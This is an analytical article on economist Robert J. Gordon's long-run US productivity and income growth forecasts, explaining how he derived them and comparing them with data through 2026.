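# Robert J. Gordon's growth forecasts and their track record

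## What did Gordon forecast, and how did he reach the numbers?

Robert J. Gordon is an American macroeconomist at Northwestern University who studies productivity and long-run growth. In papers from 2006 onward and his 2016 book, *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, he forecast that US productivity and income per person would grow far more slowly in the coming decades than they had over the previous century.

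US output per person (inflation-adjusted GDP divided by the whole population) grew about 2.0 percent a year between 1891 and 2007, fast enough to double every 35 years. In *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth*, Gordon (2014) forecast growth of 0.9 percent a year for the 25 to 40 years after 2007. At that rate, output per person would take about 77 years to double.

Behind every one of his forecasts stands an identity, an equation that is true by definition:

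output per person = output per hour × hours worked per person

Output per person equals output per hour (labor productivity) times hours per person, so its growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of the other two. Productivity and output per person can therefore grow at quite different rates. By Gordon's figures, productivity grew only 1.38 percent a year from 1972 to 1996, but hours per person rose 0.57 percent a year as women moved into paid work, so output per person grew 1.95 percent. From 1996 to 2004, productivity growth jumped to 2.54 percent a year, but hours per person fell 0.36 percent a year, so output per person grew 2.18 percent, not much faster than in the earlier period.

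Gordon measures productivity for the total economy, which covers all US output and hours, including government and nonprofits. The headline US productivity figures cover only the nonfarm business sector, where productivity usually grows faster. He needs the wider measure because the identity doesn't hold if the hours come from one part of the economy and the population from all of it. In *Revisiting U. S. Productivity Growth over the Past Century*, Gordon (2010) forecast productivity growth of 1.70 percent a year for the total economy, equivalent to 2.05 percent for nonfarm business. An accurate forecast for the total economy would therefore look about a third of a percentage point too low when compared with the headline figures.

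His forecasts also concern potential output, which is what the economy would produce at normal employment, with booms and recessions removed. Gordon (2012), in *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?*, wrote as if the financial crisis had not happened, although output per person in early 2012 was about 9 percent below the path he had forecast before the crisis. Two years later he added that actual GDP could grow 3 percent a year or more for several years, while the economy caught up, without contradicting his forecast. Forecasting potential output is standard in economics, but nobody observes it directly, so a few years of fast or slow growth can do little to show whether the forecasts are right.

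He bases his expectation of slow growth on his reading of history. He divides modern growth into three industrial revolutions: steam, cotton spinning and railroads, with their main inventions between 1750 and 1830; electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water, chemicals and the telephone, between 1870 and 1900; and computers and the internet, from about 1960. In his account the second mattered most, because it changed nearly every part of life and because many of its gains, such as the move from farm to city or from horse to jet, could happen only once. Its spin-offs, such as air conditioning and interstate highways, kept productivity growing 2.36 percent a year from 1891 to 1972, whereas computers produced similar growth for only eight years, from 1996 to 2004. He also identifies "headwinds", forces other than innovation that slow income growth. As the population ages, hours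 worked per person fall. Schooling no longer rises as it once did, so it adds less to productivity. Growing inequality means that incomes grow more slowly for the bottom 99 percent by income than they do on average, and public debt will eventually lead to higher taxes or smaller benefits, which reduce people's disposable income. In 2012 he also counted globalization and energy and environmental costs, for a total of six headwinds.

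### The 2006 forecast and the 2012 subtraction

Gordon first presented his forecast for 2007–27 in October 2006, at a conference in Groningen for the eightieth birthday of the economic historian Angus Maddison. In the 2010 revision, which gives the calculations in detail, he began with nonfarm business, where productivity had grown 2.23 percent a year from 1987 to 2007. He split that growth into three sources: more capital per hour worked, a more skilled workforce, and total factor productivity (TFP). TFP is the growth that hours, capital and education don't explain, and economists use it as a proxy for innovation.

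For 2007–27, Gordon assumed that capital would contribute 0.85 percentage points a year, a little less than in the past. He halved the contribution of workforce skills to 0.15 points because Americans aged 25 to 34 were no better educated than those aged 55 to 64. He set growth in total factor productivity (TFP) at 1.05 percent, slightly above the 0.96 percent of the previous twenty years, but thought it more likely to be lower than higher. Together these give 2.05 percent annual growth in output per hour for nonfarm business, which he converted to 1.70 percent for the total economy. Adding 0.7 percent growth in total hours gives GDP growth of 2.4 percent, and subtracting 1.0 percent growth in the working-age population gives 1.4 percent growth in output per person.

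The 2010 paper gives that last figure as 1.50 percent, but its components work out to 1.4 percent, which is also the number Gordon cited in 2012 as his 2006 forecast. The 1.50 may be left over from the original version, in which he forecast GDP growth of 2.5 percent.

In 2012 he also reached 1.4 percent by a shorter calculation. He started with the growth in output per person from 1987 to 2007, about 1.8 percent a year, and subtracted 0.2 points for the retirement of the baby boomers and another 0.2 for the plateau in education. Up to this point, the calculation was a forecast with a start date and an end date.

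Gordon's full sequence of growth rates, which he called an "exercise in subtraction", runs 1.8, 1.6, 1.4, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.2. The drop from 1.4 to 0.9 is for inequality and is supported by figures from the Berkeley economist Emmanuel Saez, in which average household income grew 1.3 percent a year from 1993 to 2008, but only 0.75 percent for the bottom 99 percent. Gordon then subtracted 0.2 for globalization, 0.2 for energy taxes, and 0.3 for debt repayment together with higher taxes and lower transfers. He gave no estimates for these later steps and only suggested that effects of this size were plausible. The numbers down to 1.4 are growth rates of output per person, while the later ones are growth rates of consumption per person among the bottom 99 percent, so the final 0.2 is not a rate of GDP or productivity growth.

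The 0.2 percent figure was not a forecast either. Gordon wrote that he had picked it for "shock value", since it was the growth rate of the United Kingdom between 1300 and 1700, and that "the particular numbers don't matter". He chose the final figure first and then found subtractions that produced it. Elsewhere in the paper he drew a smooth curve on which growth of GDP per person itself falls to 0.2 percent by 2100, and called it a "provocative fantasy".

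The arithmetic also seems inconsistent with the "faltering innovation" in the paper's subtitle. The starting point of 1.8 percent assumes that innovation continues at its 1987–2007 pace, including the internet boom. Gordon himself considered this assumption too generous. The entire drop from 1.8 to 0.2 percent comes from the headwinds.

Some critics mistook Gordon's illustration for a forecast. *No More Growth* (2012), a response from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, took his thesis to be that US productivity growth was "essentially over". Gordon had not forecast that, but he made the misreading easy, and in 2014 he himself called the 0.2 percent figure "my prediction".

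### The 2014 forecast

In the 2014 paper 0.2 percent appears again, now as a real forecast and with different working. Gordon gets there by two routes.

One begins with the 2.0 percent growth of output per person from 1891 to 2007 and subtracts five amounts:

- **Demography, 0.3.** From 1996 to 2013 hours per employee fell 0.28 percent a year and labor-force participation fell 0.32 percent, or 0.60 together. Gordon assumed a milder decline of 0.4 percent, since some people might return to work as the economy recovered. Hours per person had already been falling 0.1 percent a year over the long run, so the extra drag is 0.3.
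- **Education, 0.2.** The Harvard economist Dale Jorgenson estimated that education's contribution to growth would shrink by 0.27 points a year. Gordon rounded this down.
- **Inequality, 0.5.** Saez's data, now running to 2012, showed the bottom 99 percent falling behind average income growth by 0.53 points a year. Gordon assumed that this would continue.
- **Debt, 0.2.** This stands for future tax increases and benefit cuts. Gordon called the number "admittedly arbitrary".
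- **Slower innovation, 0.6.** Productivity grew 2.2 percent a year from 1891 to 2007 but only 1.6 percent from 1972 onward.

The other method uses the identity and is easier to test because it gives a separate forecast at each step. Productivity in the total economy grew 1.59 percent a year from 1972 to 2012. Subtracting Jorgenson's 0.27 points gives 1.3 percent for future productivity growth. The 0.4 percent annual fall in hours per person lowers growth in output per person to 0.9 percent. Subtracting 0.5 points for inequality leaves 0.4 percent growth in the income of the bottom 99 percent, and subtracting another 0.2 points for debt leaves 0.2 percent growth in their disposable income. Gordon was willing to include the weak years after 2007 in his average because his own research had found that productivity no longer rises and falls regularly with the business cycle.

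In slides for a New York conference later that year, *The End of U.S. Economic Growth Has Already Happened*, Gordon (2014) gave 2007–2032 as the period for the four forecasts and attributed 1.2 points of the 1.8-point slowdown to headwinds and 0.6 to innovation. He said he was making no prediction for TFP, which he had forecast in 2010.

The four numbers are not equally reliable, and the 0.2 seems the weakest. The 1.3 and the 0.9 come from long averages and a published estimate, with some judgment about hours. The 0.4 assumes that a twenty-year trend in inequality will continue for decades more. The last step, to 0.2, is a guess. It gives the same figure that Gordon had chosen for effect two years earlier, although the starting point and the subtractions were different.

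*Robert Gordon's Cassandra World* (2014), from the Washington think tank ITIF, objects to the demographic step. It argues that fewer working hours in an older population are not a sign of weak productivity, and so are not worth worrying about except where per-person figures matter, as in the federal budget. This is correct as a point about innovation, but it doesn't undermine the forecast for output per person. If a larger share of the population has retired, the same output per hour means less output per person.

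### The 2016 forecast

The book's forecasts run from 2015 to 2040. Gordon explained how he derived them in *Off Its Pinnacle* (2016), an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine. He split the years since 1970 into three intervals and excluded the middle one, 1994–2004, when output per hour grew 2.26 percent a year. He argued that offices and shops had replaced paper with software and flat screens in that decade and could not do so again. Growth in output per hour averaged 1.38 percent a year over the remaining years, 1970–94 and 2004–15. He subtracted 0.18 percentage points for education to reach his productivity growth forecast of 1.20 percent a year.

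He then subtracted 0.4 percentage points, mainly for retiring baby boomers, to reach 0.80 percent growth in output per person. Subtracting another 0.4 points for inequality gave 0.40 percent for median income per person, and a further 0.1 for benefit cuts or higher payroll taxes gave 0.30 percent for median disposable income. The 2016 forecast of 0.40 percent is for the median person, while the 2014 forecast of 0.4 percent was for the bottom 99 percent as a group.

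| Forecast | Measure | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006, as revised in 2010 | Labor productivity, total economy | 2007–27 | 1.7% |
| 2006, as repeated in 2012 | Output per person | 2007–27 | 1.4% |
| 2012, illustration only | Consumption per person, bottom 99 percent | Unspecified decades | 0.2% |
| 2014 | Labor productivity, total economy | 25 to 40 years from 2007 | 1.3% |
| 2014 | Output per person | same | 0.9% |
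| 2014 | Income per person, bottom 99 percent | same | 0.4% |
| 2014 | Disposable income per person, bottom 99 percent | same | 0.2% |
| 2016 | Labor productivity | 2015–40 | 1.20% |
| 2016 | Output per person | 2015–40 | 0.80% |
| 2016 | Median income per person | 2015–40 | 0.40% |
| 2016 | Median disposable income per person | 2015–40 | 0.30% |

Gordon's productivity forecasts of 2014 and 2016 are close, at 1.3 and 1.20 percent, but they rest on different assumptions. In 2014 he averaged over the whole period since 1972, including the boom of 1994–2004, and so assumed that the next few decades would bring something about as good as the internet. In 2016 he left the boom years out, and so assumed that they would not. Including those years would raise the 2016 base from 1.38 to about 1.58 percent and the forecast to about 1.40. He also deducted less for education in 2016, 0.18 points instead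 of 0.27, which offset part of the drop in the base.

Gordon (2003) acknowledged that neither economic nor statistical theory gives much guidance on how much of the past a forecaster should use. At that time he thought the years of fast growth after 1995 had some relevance for a forecast of twenty years or more. In 2010 he still relied on the average for 1987–2007, because he considered its surprises in both directions a fair sample of what the next twenty years might hold. Dropping the best decade from the sample requires the stronger assumption that nothing like that decade will recur before 2040.

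### Whether anyone can forecast innovation

Many of Gordon's early critics argued that long-run growth can't be forecast because nobody can foresee inventions. Gordon treated the economic historian Joel Mokyr as the main proponent of this view. Mokyr wrote that "history is always a bad guide to the future", and argued that scientific discoveries depend on the tools available. Pasteur could not have arrived at the germ theory of disease without a better microscope, which someone else had built decades before. Scientists now have DNA sequencing machines, powerful computers and near-instant search, and nobody can list in advance what they will find with them. On this view, a pessimist's failure to think of the next great invention is not evidence that there won't be one.

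Gordon's main reply was that his forecast requires no such list. He takes the pace of productivity growth since 1972, subtracts something for education, and assumes that innovation continues as before. The slowdown he describes "already occurred four decades ago". In his 2014 slides, Gordon presented this assumption as generous, because his forecast would prove too optimistic unless the next forty years produced innovations as important as the personal computer, the internet, the mobile phone and bar-code scanning.

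The reply answers the charge that he must name future inventions, but he is still forecasting innovation. "The same as since 1972" is a forecast, and he has to justify starting the average in 1972 and leaving out the eighty years of faster growth before it. He argues from history that the gains of the second industrial revolution were unrepeatable. Readers who accept that will find 1.3 percent reasonable, perhaps even a little high, but those who think that great clusters of inventions arrive at unpredictable intervals have no particular reason to prefer the recent average to the longer one.

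Gordon also replied that people have foreseen many inventions. Jules Verne described cars with gas combustion engines in an 1863 manuscript. In 1900 the *Ladies' Home Journal* predicted air conditioning, ready-cooked meals and photographs sent over any distance, and visitors to the 1939 World's Fair in New York saw television and models of superhighways. Gordon argued that if we can also foresee the inventions of the next few decades, we can compare them with those of the 1870s. Robots, 3-D printing, big data and driverless cars seemed to him less important.

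This second argument is weaker because Gordon chose the successful predictions in hindsight, and the same magazine article also wrongly predicted strawberries the size of baseballs. In 2012 Gordon had himself listed famous pessimistic predictions that proved wrong, including Western Union's dismissal of the telephone in 1876. He also conceded that the 1939 fair contained no hint of the computer, which later produced the only burst of fast productivity growth in his post-1972 data.

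## Has US productivity grown as slowly as he forecast?

From 2007 to 2019, US productivity grew slightly more slowly than Gordon forecast. It has grown much faster since then, and nearly all of the speed-up has come since early 2023. Over the whole period since 2007, his 2014 forecast of 1.3 percent a year now looks about 0.2 percentage points too low. His 2016 forecast of 1.20 percent a year, which covers the period from 2015, looks about 0.4 points too low.

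### The score to the third quarter of 2026

Nonfarm business productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026 and 2.1 percent over the previous year, according to the latest official figures, reported in the Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Productivity has grown 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, the last quarter before the pandemic, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019. The average since 1947 is 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The recent pace is therefore ordinary by postwar standards and fast only compared with the 2010s.

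Gordon's forecasts cover the total economy, while nonfarm business accounts for about 76 percent of GDP. The Bureau publishes no matching series for the total economy, but in *A New Interpretation of Productivity Growth Dynamics* (2022), Gordon and the Princeton economist Hassan Sayed built one from the Bureau's unpublished data on hours. They found that from 2010 to 2019 productivity grew 0.77 percent a year in the total economy and 1.1 percent in the business sector, a gap of about 0.3 points. The gap was 0.24 points from 2020 to early 2022, where their series ends. For later years, subtracting 0.3 points from the nonfarm figure gives a reasonable estimate for the total economy.

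| Period | Gordon's forecast | Total economy | Nonfarm business |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–19 | 1.3% | about 1.2% | 1.5% |
| 2015–19 | 1.20% | about 1.0% | about 1.3% |
| 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 1.3% and 1.20% | about 1.9% | 2.2% |
| 2007 to third quarter of 2026 | 1.3% | about 1.5% | about 1.8% |
| 2015 to third quarter of 2026 | 1.20% | about 1.6% | about 1.9% |

Each period starts in the fourth quarter of the year shown. Only the 1.5 and 2.2 percent figures come directly from the Bureau. The 2015–19 row uses Gordon and Sayed's averages for 2017–19 (1.06 percent for the total economy and 1.47 percent for business) and assumes that 2016 matched the average for 2010–16. The estimates could easily be off by 0.1 percentage points.

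Against the headline series, Gordon's 2014 forecast was 0.5 points too low, but more than half of that gap arises because the headline series is the wrong one for the comparison. For his 2016 forecast, the gap is 0.7 points, of which the choice of series accounts for 0.3.

Direct evidence on the total economy shows slightly slower productivity growth before the pandemic than the table suggests. Gordon (2018), in *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation*, calculated growth of 0.97 percent a year from 2006 to the end of 2016. He chose those dates because unemployment was almost the same at both ends, 4.6 and 4.7 percent, so the recession between them should barely distort the average. By this measure, growth was slower than even Gordon had forecast, and his was the most pessimistic of the prominent forecasts.

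The 1.3 percent forecast is accurate partly because of its starting date. Gordon published it in 2014 but counted from 2007, so seven weak years were already in the data. Since publication, growth has been closer to 1.6 percent, which makes the error about 0.3 points rather than 0.2.

His earliest forecast, by contrast, was too high. In 2010 he expected productivity in the total economy to grow 1.70 percent a year from 2007 to 2027, and with little more than a year of that period left, growth has averaged about 1.5 percent. He cut the forecast to 1.3 percent and then to 1.20 percent as slow growth continued, shortly before growth recovered. He seems to have given the most recent data too much weight.

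Gordon's 2016 forecast seems to have been too low mainly because of the base period he chose. Projecting the 1972–2012 average of 1.59 percent forward from 2015 would have been almost exactly right so far, but Gordon left out the boom that began in the mid-1990s. He gave two reasons for this in *Slower U.S. Growth in the Long- and Medium-Run* (2015). The first was that productivity had grown even more slowly from 2004 to 2014 than from 1970 to 1996. The second was that other signs of the boom had faded. Growth in manufacturing capacity had risen from 2.5 percent a year before 1995 to over 6 percent in the late 1990s, then turned negative by 2011–12, and computer prices had stopped falling so fast relative to performance. This is good evidence that the boom had ended, but not that there wouldn't be another by 2040.

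The 2016 forecast runs to 2040. For it to come true, productivity in the total economy would have to grow only about 0.9 percent a year from now on, slower than in any long period before the 2010s but slightly faster than in the 2010s.

### Why growth swung so much

Gordon and Sayed attribute most of the swings in productivity growth before 2023 to how firms adjust hours of work. Productivity growth is output growth minus hours growth, so it changes whenever firms adjust hours faster or slower than output. Hiring and firing cost money, so firms normally wait to see whether a change in demand will last. When sales pick up, output rises first and hours follow over the next few quarters. Productivity therefore jumps and then falls back, even without any innovation.

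Gordon and Sayed argue that firms panicked in the 2008–09 recession and cut hours far more than the fall in output would normally have led them to. They put the extra reduction at 10 percent of hours over six quarters. Because hours fell further than output, business productivity grew 6.6 percent in 2009. Firms then spent years rehiring, so hours grew unusually fast relative to output. Business productivity growth dropped to 0.88 percent a year from 2010 to 2016, then rose to 1.47 percent in 2017–19.

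The same thing happened faster in the pandemic. Gordon and Sayed's (2024) update, *A New Interpretation of U.S. Productivity Growth Dynamics, 1950-2023*, reported productivity growth of 5.6 percent in 2020 and then a decline of 0.5 percent a year over 2021 and 2022. The boom and slump roughly cancelled out, and growth averaged about 1.5 percent over the three years, the same as in nonfarm business from 2007 to 2019.

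They estimated these effects by relating the change in hours to current and past changes in output, with a second set of coefficients that applied only in recessions. A "recovery effect" then reversed the excess layoffs over the following years. They fitted the equation to data for 2007–19 and used it to simulate 2020–22, which was outside the sample. This is a fairly demanding test, and the simulation matched actual hours and productivity almost exactly. The main weaknesses are that the sample contains only one recession and that they assumed, rather than found, that rehiring eventually reverses all of the excess layoffs.

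Two other things complicate the pandemic numbers. Low-productivity service industries lost a disproportionate share of their output in 2020, which raised the national average without making any firm more efficient. To remove this effect, Gordon and Sayed built a second index from 17 industries, holding each industry's share of output at its 2019 level. Output can also be measured in two ways. GDP counts spending, while gross domestic income counts what people and firms earn. The two should be equal but never quite are. Using the average of the two, Gordon and Sayed calculated that business productivity grew 2.11 percent a year from the start of 2020 to early 2022. It grew only 1.15 percent a year in the official figures, which use GDP alone. In mid-2022 an economist could have reported either a revival or continued stagnation, depending on the measure.

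Gordon and Sayed sorted the 17 industries into goods producers, services whose staff could work from home, and services that need personal contact. The work-from-home services accounted for more than all of the growth in productivity from 2020 to early 2022. Productivity among goods producers surged and then slumped, while productivity in contact services fell throughout. This doesn't prove that working from home made people more productive, since the work-from-home services differ from restaurants and hospitals in many other ways. Even if working from home did raise productivity, the gain may be a one-time rise in its level, because a firm can move its office staff to remote work only once.

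The period since early 2023 is harder to explain this way. The Bureau's index implies that nonfarm business productivity grew about 2.6 percent a year from then until the second quarter of 2026, compared with about 1.6 percent over the previous three and a quarter years. Output kept growing while hours hardly changed. In 2024 output rose 2.9 percent and hours fell 0.1 percent, and in 2025 output rose 2.5 percent and hours rose 0.4 percent. The end of post-pandemic rehiring can explain a return to the old pace, but not three years of growth well above it. AI is one of several possible explanations for the rest.

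The size of the speed-up is also uncertain. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) lowered its estimates of hours worked for most of 2024 and 2025 but left output through the third quarter of 2025 unchanged. The revision and a new quarter of data together raised estimated productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year, a change about as large as the whole error in Gordon's 2014 forecast. Growth in single quarters is an even less reliable guide, as it ran at an annual rate of −0.9 percent in early 2025 and 5.2 percent two quarters later.

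### Gordon's second thoughts

By 2024 Gordon had become less pessimistic about the 2010s. Two years earlier he and Sayed had called them a "dismal decade", with the slowest productivity growth of any decade in US history. They repeat that ranking in their 2024 paper, but estimate that without the layoffs and the rehiring that followed, business productivity would have grown 1.9 percent a year from 2010 to 2019 instead of 1.1 percent. They infer that worries about "secular stagnation", a lasting condition of slow growth, have been overstated.

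The 1.9 percent describes the past, and Gordon did not present it as a new forecast. But it would correspond to about 1.6 percent for the total economy, well above his forecasts of 1.3 and 1.20 percent. In that sense he has raised his estimate of what the economy can do.

The estimate probably overstates the decade's underlying growth, though. The rehiring that held productivity down after 2009 reversed the layoffs that had pushed it up in 2009, and a window that opens in 2010 leaves out those layoffs. Over 2007–19 as a whole, the two effects should roughly cancel by Gordon and Sayed's own assumption. The growth rate for those years, 1.5 percent for nonfarm business or about 1.2 percent for the total economy, seems a better guide to the underlying pace before the pandemic.

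### How other forecasters did

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes economic forecasts for Congress, also expected slow growth. Gordon and Sayed note that in January 2020 it forecast productivity growth of 1.4 percent a year in the total economy for 2020–30. Gordon uses the same measure, so the forecasts can be compared directly. Productivity has grown about 1.9 percent a year since the end of 2019, so the CBO's forecast has been about 0.5 points too low and Gordon's 2016 forecast about 0.7 points too low. In 2022 Gordon and Sayed pointed out that the CBO would have to lower its forecast further if the pace of the 2010s continued, but growth has been faster than that.

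Gordon and the CBO had disagreed more sharply about GDP. Gordon calculated in 2014 that potential output would grow 1.6 percent a year, while the CBO assumed 2.2 percent. By his estimate, the CBO's forecast for 2024 overstated real GDP by $2 trillion and understated federal debt by nine percent of GDP. The CBO's growth rate has held up better, at least in recent years. Nonfarm business output grew 2.5 percent a year from the end of 2019 to mid-2026. Since nonfarm business makes up about three-quarters of GDP, total GDP would have grown about 1.9 percent a year even if the rest of the economy had not grown. Actual output can grow faster than potential output for a while, but a gap this large over six and a half years is hard to attribute to the business cycle.

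In 2014, Gordon subtracted 0.27 points for education, a figure he took from Dale Jorgenson. Later work by Jorgenson and coauthors, which Gordon cited in 2018, projected a smaller drop in education's contribution, from 0.25 points a year in 1990–2014 to 0.10 points in 2014–24. If Gordon had subtracted 0.15 points instead, his 2014 method would have produced a forecast of about 1.4 percent, slightly closer to the outcome.

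### Whether the statistics miss free digital goods

Many economists have objected that official productivity figures miss much of what digital technology provides. GDP mostly counts goods and services at the prices people pay for them. Search engines, online maps and video calls cost their users nothing, and measured spending may fall when Wikipedia replaces a printed encyclopedia. If these benefits have grown quickly, true productivity has grown faster than the official rate.

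Gordon replies in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* that GDP has always missed such gains and missed more of them before 1970. Running water spared households from carrying water in buckets, electric light replaced smoky and dangerous lamps, and far fewer infants died. The price of a water connection or a light bulb captures little of this. If statisticians missed similar amounts of growth before and after 1970, correcting the error would raise growth in both periods and leave the slowdown the same size. If they missed more before 1970, as Gordon argues, the slowdown was larger than the official figures show.

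The timing also weakens the mismeasurement objection. Gordon observes that Google, Amazon and Wikipedia had already reached their present form by 2006, before the slowest decade began. Productivity growth in the total economy fell from 2.61 percent a year in 1996–2004 to 0.77 percent in 2010–19. For mismeasurement to explain the whole drop, output in 2019 would have to have been about 20 percent higher than the official figure, on top of whatever the statistics already missed in the earlier years. Matching the slower pace of 1973–95 would take only about 5 percent, so mismeasurement could more plausibly explain why the 2010s looked worse than the 1970s and 1980s.

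The reply is strong as an argument about the slowdown. The claim that GDP missed more before 1970 is harder to verify, because someone would have to compare the value of clean water and surviving children with the value of a search engine. Gordon's history makes the claim believable but doesn't measure it. This debate doesn't affect how accurate his forecasts were, since he was forecasting productivity as official statistics measure it.

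## Have Americans' incomes grown as slowly as he forecast?

Output per person grew about 1.3 percent a year from 2007 to 2025. That is close to Gordon's oldest forecast, 1.4 percent for 2007–27, and 0.4 percentage points above his 2014 forecast of 0.9 percent. In 2016 he forecast 0.80 percent a year from 2015, but growth has been 1.8 percent. More than half of that error comes from hours of work per person, which rose when he expected them to fall. After-tax incomes have also grown faster than he forecast, although the median household has gained little since 2019.

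### Why the starting year matters

Gordon's early checks suggested that his forecast was too optimistic. In 2012 he gave two possible explanations for why output per person was already 8 or 9 percent below the path he had projected before the crisis. Either the economy was running 9 percent below its potential, or potential output had grown more slowly than 1.4 percent a year.

Gordon checked again with data to the third quarter of 2013, when output per person was $50,022 in 2009 prices. He calculated that this was 3.5 percent lower than if it had grown by only 0.8 percent a year from the end of 2007. The 0.8 percent was his figure for annual growth in the disposable income of the bottom 99 percent, before any deduction for slower innovation. He acknowledged that comparing it with average output made the economy's performance look better.

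Growth has picked up since then. US output per person grew only 0.6 percent a year from 2007 to 2015, then 1.8 percent a year from 2015 to 2025. From 2009, the bottom of the recession, to 2025, it grew 1.7 percent a year. These rates are calculated by dividing output in *Real gross domestic product (chain-type quantity index)* by the head count in *Population*. Both series are on FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data site, which republishes GDP figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA).

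By 2025 output per person was about 2 percent below Gordon's 1.4 percent path and 7 percent above his 0.9 percent path. It would have to grow about 2.5 percent a year in 2026 and 2027 to reach the 1.4 percent path by 2027. It grew 1.8 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to FRED's *Real gross domestic product per capita*, so the 2006 forecast of 1.4 percent will probably turn out about 0.1 percentage points too high.

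Later data revisions would add less than 0.05 percentage points to either growth rate. Quarterly figures in Equibles' *Real Gross Domestic Product*, which include the BEA's September 2026 revision, show output growing 18.0 percent from 2020 to 2025, compared with 17.6 percent in the older annual data.

The choice of 2007 or 2015 as the starting year matters because Gordon was forecasting potential output, and some of the growth after 2015 came from unemployed people finding work. Unemployment averaged 4.6 percent in 2007, 5.3 percent in 2015 and a little over 4 percent in 2025. Because unemployment was fairly similar in 2007 and 2025, 1.3 percent is a reasonable estimate of potential growth between those years.

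Starting in 2015 makes the economy's growth look slightly faster. A one-point fall in unemployment adds about 1 percent to hours worked, or 0.1 points a year over a decade. Doubling that to allow for people who had stopped looking for work and later returned would still leave about 0.8 points of the 2016 forecast's one-point error unexplained.

The Congressional Budget Office's estimates of potential output also suggest that Gordon's forecast was too low. In 2014 he added population growth of 0.60 to 0.65 percent to his forecast for output per person and got potential GDP growth of 1.50 to 1.55 percent a year. He was about right on population, which grew 0.6 percent a year from 2015 to 2025. But the CBO's early 2025 estimates, in FRED's *Real Potential Gross Domestic Product*, show potential GDP growing 2.3 percent a year in 2025 and 2026. That may be somewhat high, because population growth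 has slowed sharply since the estimates were made.

Americans have not made up the income they lost relative to the old trend. In 2013 output per person was about 10 percent below the level it would have reached by growing 2 percent a year from 2007, and in 2025 it was about 12 percent below. But most of the loss had already happened when Gordon published his 2014 forecast, and growth since then has been only slightly slower than the 2 percent of the previous century. He expected growth to stay below half that rate for decades.

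### The error in hours of work

The error in each forecast of output per person splits into an error in productivity and an error in hours per person.

| Period | Measure | Forecast | Actual | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–25 | Output per person | 0.9% | 1.3% | 0.4 |
| 2007–25 | Productivity | 1.3% | about 1.5% | 0.2 |
| 2007–25 | Hours per person | −0.4% | about −0.2% | 0.2 |
| 2015–25 | Output per person | 0.80% | 1.8% | 1.0 |
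| 2015–25 | Productivity | 1.20% | about 1.6% | 0.4 |
| 2015–25 | Hours per person | −0.4% | about +0.2% | 0.6 |

The productivity estimates run to the third quarter of 2026, and the figures for hours come from subtracting those estimates from output per person. Each could be off by 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points. The 2006 forecast did well partly because its errors offset each other. Productivity grew more slowly than the 1.7 percent a year Gordon expected, but hours per person fell slightly less than the 0.3 percent a year his figures implied.

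Direct data on hours show the same turn around 2015. The BEA's totals for employees, which exclude the self-employed, come to 784 hours per American in 2007, 755 in 2015, 779 in 2019 and 777 in 2022 (DBnomics, *Hours Worked by Full-Time and Part-Time Employees by Industry*). Hours per person fell about 0.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2015, a little faster than Gordon forecast, then recovered nearly all of the loss by 2019.

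Gordon allowed for some recovery in labor-force participation (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one), because the depressed job market of 2013 was keeping some younger and middle-aged adults out of the labor force, but he allowed for too little. Participation fell only from 62.7 percent in 2015 to about 62.4 percent in 2025. If it had kept falling at its 1996–2013 rate, it would have dropped below 61 percent.

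The baby boomers retired as expected, which reduced labor force participation. But participation among people aged 25 to 54 rose from about 81 percent in 2015 to over 83 percent in 2025, which made up for most of the loss.

Gordon also left out the growth in the share of the population aged 16 and over, which was 0.25 percent a year from 1996 to 2013 in his own table. This growth raises hours per person because children don't work. He dropped it because official projections had the adult population and the total population both growing about 0.6 percent a year. But the number of adults in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' household survey grew 0.9 percent a year, from about 251 million in 2015 to about 274 million in 2025. That is nearly 0.3 points faster than projected, which equals about half of his error on hours.

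Immigration probably contributed, since most immigrants arrive as adults of working age. Gordon had named it in 2012 and 2016 as a way to offset the boomers' retirement, and in 2016 he called a substantial increase the best available offset. Population growth rose from 0.2 percent in 2021 to 0.9 percent in 2024, mainly because of immigration. In 2014 an economist could hardly have predicted this change in policy and circumstances, but a forecast covering 25 years or more has to allow for such changes in both directions.

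The rise in hours does not seem to be merely cyclical. CBO estimates in CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023* show that potential hours in nonfarm business, meaning hours at normal employment, grew 0.9 percent a year from 2017 to 2023. The population grew 0.5 percent a year over the same period, so potential hours per person rose about 0.4 percent a year, whereas Gordon forecast a decline of the same size.

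His demographic headwind has appeared more recently. Nonfarm business hours hardly changed in 2024 and 2025, while the population grew 0.9 and 0.5 percent, so hours per person in that sector fell by an average of about 0.6 percent a year. Output per person kept growing at its earlier pace only because productivity sped up. The youngest boomers reach 70 in 2034, and immigration no longer helps much. The population grew less than 0.4 percent over the year to early 2026, according to quarterly FRED figures. A decline in hours per person of 0.4 percent a year looks more plausible for the next decade than it was for the last one.

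### Incomes of the bottom 99 percent

In 2014, Gordon forecast that income for the bottom 99 percent would grow 0.4 percent a year and that their disposable income would grow 0.2 percent. Both forecasts were almost certainly too low, and this can be shown without settling how fast inequality has risen.

Average disposable income per person, after inflation, rose from $39,954 in 2007 to $52,095 in 2024, according to BEA data in DBnomics' *Selected Per Capita Product and Income Series in Current and Chained Dollars*. That is about 1.6 percent a year. If the bottom 99 percent had gained only 0.2 percent a year, they would have fallen behind the average by 1.4 points a year, nearly three times the gap Gordon assumed. In that case, if the top 1 percent had 15 percent of all disposable income in 2007, they would have had about a third of it by 2024. If inequality had risen as fast as Gordon expected,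 the bottom 99 percent would have gained about 1.1 percent a year.

The 2016 forecast does no better on this test. Average disposable income grew 2.1 percent a year from 2015 to 2024, while Gordon forecast 0.30 percent for the median person. For his forecast to be right, the median would have had to grow 1.8 points a year more slowly than the average. He assumed a gap of 0.4 points.

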